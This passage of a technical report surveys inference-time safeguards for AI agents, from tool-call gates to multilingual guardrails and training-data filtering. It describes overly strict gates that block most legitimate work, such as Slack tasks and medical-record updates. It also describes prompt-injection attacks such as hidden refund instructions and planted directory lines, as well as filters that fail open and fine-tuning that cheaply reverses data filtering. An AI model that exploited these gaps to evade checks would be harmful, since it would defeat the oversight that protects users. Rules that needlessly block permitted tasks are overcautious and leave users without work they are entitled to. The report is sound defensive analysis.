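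Rules worked better when the recordings contained the history they needed. For bank transfers, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the approval rule with one that flags only payments to recipients who aren't in the account's records. The share of harmless banking runs with false alarms fell from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but in 700 runs from many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

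Temporal rules can also include time limits. In one example, an agent may export data only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. The monitoring software allowed an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export when it was made 48 hours after consent. The researchers invented the logs for this example because none of the three attack benchmarks they examined records the time of each action.

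An attacker may be able to falsify the history. When the researchers planted one line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker, 94% of the flagged bank transfers and 99% of the flagged emails passed the check. They fixed this by trusting a name only if it came from the response to a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, the planted line never worked, and detection stayed the same. The fix doesn't help if an attacker controls the system that answers the lookup.

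### Why a shell is harder to govern

A refund tool has a name and typed arguments, so the gate can read the amount directly. Instead of such tools, coding agents often have a shell, which can run any command on a computer. From the command `python report.py`, the gate can't determine which files the script will read or where it will send them. Running the script to find out could do the damage the gate is supposed to prevent.

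Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, solve this by running each command provisionally:

1. Run the command on a disposable layer over the file system, and hold any network requests.
2. Record the command's system calls and translate them into simple actions, such as read, copy and upload.
3. Check these actions against the policy, using labels that record how sensitive each file is.
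4. If the policy allows them, save the changes and send the requests. Otherwise discard both.

The labels move with the data. Suppose `servers.csv` is sensitive, `report.txt` is public, and the policy allows uploads of public files only.

| Command | Label of `report.txt` afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | Public | Allow |
| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Sensitive | Allow |
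| Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | Refuse |

The two upload commands are identical, so a rule based only on the command would have to allow or refuse both. Copying the data through several temporary files doesn't help an attacker, because each copy inherits the label.

System calls don't show exactly which data a program used. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them, which can cause false alarms. On two benchmarks for coding agents, it blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs and every attack within its scope.

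Tether doesn't cover some attacks that a company would care about. It can't track data inside a database or a background service, although it can block access to them altogether. It also can't detect an attack that breaks no rule about files or networks, such as a deliberate bug in code that the agent was supposed to edit.

Sistla and colleagues used a proof checker to verify that adding permissive rules can't override a required one. The proof assumes a correct translation from system calls to actions. They tested the translation on randomly generated sequences of file operations whose correct translation they knew in advance.

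### Restricting where data can go

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks individual values in a similar way. It separates the planning of a task from the reading of untrusted material:

1. One language model sees the user's request, but none of the untrusted material, and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. A second model, which can't use tools, extracts values from material such as emails.
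3. An interpreter runs the program and attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against the policy.

Suppose a customer asks the airline's assistant to forward a receipt to the address in an email that also contains a hidden instruction to refund another booking. The program has no refund step, and the hidden instruction can't add one. The email could still supply a false address, so the interpreter has to check whether the receipt may go there.

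This separation makes some tasks impossible. In its main configuration, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, while the same agent without it completed 84%. Yu and colleagues report losses of 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. A likely reason, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is that a plan fixed in advance can be too rigid when the right next step depends on what the agent finds.

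Yu and colleagues measured a similar drawback with simpler rules, which mostly allow an action only if the user named its recipient or other target. Payments can also go to recipients in the account's history. AgentDojo has four sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Harmless tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
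| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3%, 0.0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
| Slack messages | 70.5%, 0.0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

The loss is largest for Slack, a workplace messaging service, because many of its tasks depend on information the agent finds by reading. If a user asks for a summary of the article Bob posted, the agent has to open a link the user never typed. An attacker's link also comes from a message, so the rule blocks both.

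The attack results need some caution because AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote their own, and some clauses cover exactly what the attacks target. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, the hidden instructions still led to a payment to someone in the account's history. The rules allow such payments, and the benchmark doesn't count them as successful attacks.

Permissions based on each request have a different weakness. Progent, an earlier system, has a language model write rules for every task. In the same banking tests, attacks on Progent succeeded 5.6% of the time, and it completed 62.5% of the harmless tasks. Most of the successful attacks involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month". This request doesn't name an account, so rules based on it can't specify the right one.

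### Wrong rules and missing rules

The main objection to gates is that they enforce wrong rules as reliably as right ones. Ravindran and Deochake write that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and warn about wrong rules, missing exceptions and incomplete facts.

In experiments with airline rules, some restrictions on tool calls blocked correct actions. Reddy and colleagues tested a gate meant to catch incorrect baggage charges, but 40 of the 42 calls it blocked were part of the correct solution. Their cancellation gate was right all 161 times and accounted for almost all of the improvement in task success. In NOMOS, the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a ban on using the flight-update tool for those bookings. The same tool changes the cabin, so the ban also blocked cabin upgrades that another clause allows.

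Rules can also be too strict for daily use. Mondl and colleagues used a language model to code 88 rules for agents that handle medical records, only 23 of which earlier researchers had coded by hand. When they replayed recordings of ordinary tasks, their rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They present this as better coverage of the policy, but they didn't measure how many tasks an agent could still complete.

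The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before making a change. A live agent might complete these steps after a refusal and then succeed, which a replay can't show. If the agent didn't complete them, nearly every update would fail. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly narrow rules lead developers to switch off the protections entirely.

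It helps to make the gate fail closed, meaning that it refuses any action it can't finish checking. If the airline's booking database is offline and the gate can't look up a fare, a gate that fails open would pay the $340 refund, while one that fails closed would stop all refunds until the database is back. Mondl and colleagues' gate fails closed. Reddy and colleagues let a call through if the gate's own code crashes, to avoid blocking valid requests.

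A rule's wording can determine whether it fails open or closed when a value is missing. In NOMOS, a rule of the form "block if the amount exceeds the fare" does nothing when the fare is missing, whereas "allow only if the amount is at most the fare" blocks the call. Failing closed doesn't help when the rule itself is wrong, because it still runs without any error.

Developers can find wrong rules by testing them as they would other software. Ravindran and Deochake recommend checking that the tests exercise every rule, and deliberately introducing errors to see whether any test fails (mutation testing). For the refund rule, a developer could change "at most the fare" to "less than the fare". Tests with refunds of $280 and $340 on a $300 ticket would still pass, so the developer would know to add a test for exactly $300.

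Rules can also be tested on recorded conversations. A telecoms policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. NOMOS turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is when an agent should request it. The rule passed all the structural checks. Yu and colleagues exposed the mistake by replaying the rule on conversations that had ended successfully, where it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

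Test writers should work from the policy, not the rules. The hand-written airline rules that Yu and colleagues used for comparison contained the same error about basic economy as the compiled rules, so the two sets agreed on all 228 calls that the compiled rules refused. The error was discovered only when a separate language model compared a sample of refusals with the full policy.

ActGov, by Zhang and colleagues, searches for errors in the rules automatically. It describes each situation with a limited set of facts, such as whether a tool sends data outside the company. Before deployment, a solver looks for any combination of facts in which the rules would allow an action that a safety requirement forbids. If the solver finds such a combination, a language model revises the rules and the solver checks them again. Administrators then review the finished rules. The solver can check only stated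 requirements, and some of the facts come from a language model that interprets text while the agent runs. If that model records an attacker's address as one that the customer supplied, the verified rules can still allow the payment.

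## Combining the methods and testing the whole system

Inference-time checks can complement training because they only have to catch the violations that training leaves. If a trained model breaks a rule in 2% of its replies and a filter catches 95% of violations, 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of replies still break the rule. If the filter misses half of the violations that training leaves, 1% of replies still break it.

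The same filter can catch 95% of violations before the model is trained and only 50% afterward. Suppose that before training, the model breaks the rule in 2,000 of 10,000 replies, and that 1,800 of these violations are obvious and 200 are subtle. The filter catches all the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones, or 95% of the total. Training then eliminates the obvious violations, leaving the 200 subtle ones, which are 2% of replies. The filter still misses 100 of these, so users get fewer blocked replies but the same number of harmful ones. A developer should therefore measure the filter on violations that the trained model produces.

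If the same classifier is used both in training and as an output filter, the filter may add no protection. Once training has removed every reply that the classifier flags, the only violations left are ones it scores as safe, so the filter misses them too. Keeping at least one check out of training avoids this.

Extra layers also add false alarms. Two filters that each block 0.5% of harmless requests will together block between 0.5% and 1%, depending on how often they block the same ones.

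### How often safeguards fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for checks on AI agents' actions. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which the checks should block. One layer was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
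|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second judge missed 29 of the 59 harmful actions that the first one missed. Some actions may be hard for any language model to judge, but Yang couldn't establish how much of the overlap this explains. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

Similar overlaps appear in ordinary software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. It also cites a study of code from twelve language models, where majority voting among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

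A layer that fails independently of the others can still add little if it misses many violations. Yang's rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in the two collections that the rules' developers had used to tune or patch them, but 52.9% in a collection covering unfamiliar topics. A layer that misses half of all violations lets through about half of those that another layer misses, even if the two fail independently.

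Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to what a layer adds. Yang's extension of the rules to cover cloud computing let them catch more actions on their own, but none that a group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions, but for each group of three judges, it caught two or three that the group had failed to stop. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for similar reasons that research should often favour safety techniques with unusual failures over more reliable ones that fail in the same situations as existing techniques.

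Rules and a judge may not fail independently, even though the prediction for the two combined almost exactly matched the measurement. Only seven actions got past both, and Yang's formal test of independence was inconclusive. Nobody was trying to defeat the layers either, and Yang warns that someone familiar with the rules could word a harmful action to avoid every rule.

The results also depend on what happens to uncertain cases. One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. A company without reviewers should use the second figure.

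### What a clean test result proves

If a system violates a rule at rate p, the probability that n independent tests produce no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). This probability falls to 5% when np is about 3. If all n tests are clean, the violation rate is therefore at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 clean tests, this bound is 0.1%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this bound to publicly available safety tests. If a system produced no violations on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the upper bound on its violation rate would be 0.57%. A system with a true rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 about 59% of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence against violations that rare.

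A single violation in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16%. After fixing the fault, the developer needs a new set of tests to restore the 0.1% bound, because the fix was designed around one of the original 3,000.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are really 300 prompts with ten paraphrases each, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ the correlation. Here the divisor is 1.9, so the 3,000 tests count as about 1,580 independent tests and the bound is roughly 0.19%. If an expert makes a hundred attempts to break the system and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial.

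Running each prompt once can miss violations too. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of repeated runs even at temperature zero, the least random setting. A prompt that fails 5.5% of the time would pass three runs in a row about 84% of the time.

The 3/n rule applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose all 3,000 clean tests are in English, but 10% of the airline's customers write in Farsi and the assistant breaks a rule in 5% of those conversations. The overall violation rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the 0.1% limit given by the rule. Kaur compared harmful prompts from two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how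 closely the tests resemble real attacks.

Testing layers separately gives a weaker guarantee than multiplying their results suggests. If two layers each pass 1,500 tests without a failure, the upper bound on each layer's failure rate is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. Multiplying the two bounds gives 0.0004%, but this is valid only if the layers fail independently. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 2020 result that doesn't require independence. It applies when a violation has to get past both layers and neither layer failed any test. The bound is then 3 divided by the total number of tests, which here is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

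### A test procedure

A developer can test the combined system in this order:

1. Take one rule at a time and write down which layers should enforce it.
2. Run allowed cases, which must pass.
3. Run forbidden cases, which must fail.
4. Look for paths that skip the check.
5. Make the check time out or crash, and see what the system releases.
6. Repeat everything after each change to the model, the policy or the check.

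For the airline's assistant, the second and third steps could include these cases:

| Rule | Must pass | Must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | A complete refund record | A record cut off at the length limit |
| Refund at most the fare | $300 on a $300 ticket | A second $200 refund on the same ticket |
| No uncertain fares | A fare the assistant has just looked up | A fare for a route missing from the database |
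| Pay only after confirmation | $280, after the customer agrees to $280 | $280, after the customer agrees to $200 |

The allowed cases matter because a system that refuses everything passes every forbidden case. Recording which layer stopped each forbidden case is also useful, because if the model always refuses first, the test doesn't show whether the filter behind it works.

Ordinary conversations test a filter poorly for the same reason. At a violation rate of 2%, 3,000 conversations contain only about 60 violations. If the filter catches 57 of them, its measured miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%. The developer can get more cases by sending forbidden replies straight to the filter, though invented violations may be easier to spot than the trained model's own.

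Paths that skip a check can be hard to notice. In December 2025, a developer reported in *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working* that a filter on Microsoft's platform never triggered when an agent used the model. A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter worked in direct tests, but that the platform might not be applying it to agents. An airline might have similar gaps in its phone line, its staff console, or the code that retries failed requests.

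The filter in the fifth step can also fail. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response then includes an error message, and the filter fails open unless the airline's program checks for that message and withholds the reply.

Repeating the tests matters because a model can change without the developer's knowledge. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. Most of these substitutions were visible only in the field that records which model replied. A new version can also shift the balance between misses and false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 harmful actions and raised 76 false alarms on 379 harmless ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and raised 4. A company that upgraded this judge would have received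 far fewer complaints from users while missing more than four times as many harmful actions.

### Guardrails in other languages and contexts

A filter that follows a written policy should give the same verdict whichever language the policy is in. For *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, researchers from Mozilla wrote 30 questions, in both English and Farsi, that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask. Three language models answered them, and three guardrails judged each answer against an English policy and its Farsi translation. The table shows how often the verdict on the same answer changed with the language of the policy. A change means a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale for the first two guardrails, and a switch between pass and fail for the third.

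| Guardrail | Verdicts that changed, by answering model |
|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0% to 3.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10% to 21% |
| Glider | 36% to 53% |

FlowJudge was the most consistent, partly because it gave nearly everything a high score. A Farsi-speaking researcher gave one model's Farsi answers an average of 3.55 out of 5, while FlowJudge gave them about 4.7. The gap was less than half as large for the same model's English answers. The researchers ran FlowJudge and Glider only once, so some of Glider's changes may be random.

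Some errors came from missing knowledge about the user's situation. Advising someone to contact their country's embassy is usually harmless, but it can endanger a person who is fleeing that country's government. Guardrails also confidently confirmed legal deadlines they couldn't look up. A follow-up, *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026), describes a session in which 35 participants compared judges with and without tools such as web search. The verdicts matched 90% of the time. In one case, a judge with tools found a factual error that the other had missed and lowered the verdict from pass to borderline. But a judge with a search tool won't always use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per run, and GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2.

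*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) covers 61 model configurations in ten languages, with 1.9 million responses, and reports that some models fail more often in English. A developer therefore needs separate safety results for each language that customers use.

### When someone else runs the model

An inference-time check works only if whoever runs the system applies it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the output filter, the token mask or the tool gate. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) add in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that further fine-tuning can often undo safety training cheaply.

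This matters less for the refund cap than for dangerous knowledge. An airline can run a downloaded model behind its own tool gate, and a stranger with a copy of the same model still can't reach the airline's payment system. But if the model can explain how to make a weapon, the stranger can get that information without access to the airline's systems. For a released model, enforcing rules against dangerous knowledge depends on what training put into the weights or kept out of them.

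### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model that never reads about a dangerous subject is harder to misuse. They used biology questions that serve as a safer stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons, and filtered the training text as follows:

1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
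2. A program keeps every training document that contains fewer than two of these terms.
3. The strict version of the filter discards the rest. A milder version, for the final phase of training, sends them to a classifier that rescues harmless ones.

The strict filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training, and filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Those trained on the filtered data did much worse on the biology questions, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

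Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information that a user puts in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped the models from using the passage, so the two methods complemented each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

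Filtering training data also works better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text from training data hasn't reliably made models resist requests for toxic replies, perhaps because producing such replies takes no precise facts. Likewise, an airline couldn't enforce its refund cap by filtering, since a model only has to write a number to exceed it.

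Later work has made filtering more precise or combined it with other training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, and reports that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter the data and also train the model to do worse on the unwanted subject. After every 50 ordinary steps on filtered text, they take one step that raises the loss on some of the removed documents. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and measured how many million tokens of medical text an attacker needs to make each model match an unfiltered one.

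| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, DETER requires about 20 times as much fine-tuning text as document filtering alone, and its advantage grows with model size. But that text is only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. DETER also somewhat weakened the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

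Maiwald and colleagues measured the cost of reversing a training-data filter. They removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn from amino-acid sequences much as language models learn from text. The filter worked better in larger models and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, this cost at most about $80 in computing time. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

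Both figures are for an attacker who already has suitable data. For real weapons research, obtaining that data could be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues point out that even the harmless stand-in datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create.

A model's lack of knowledge also doesn't determine how quickly it can learn. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights. The pairs (2, 3) and (1, 6) both multiply the input by 6, so the networks behave identically. If one training step raises each weight by 0.01 times the other, the products become 6.13 and 6.37, so the second network changes almost three times as much. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* models. Rescaling the filtered model's weights in this way raised its accuracy after fine-tuning by 8.7 percentage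 points. Before publishing a model, a developer should therefore try fine-tuning attacks with several rescalings and learning rates, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.
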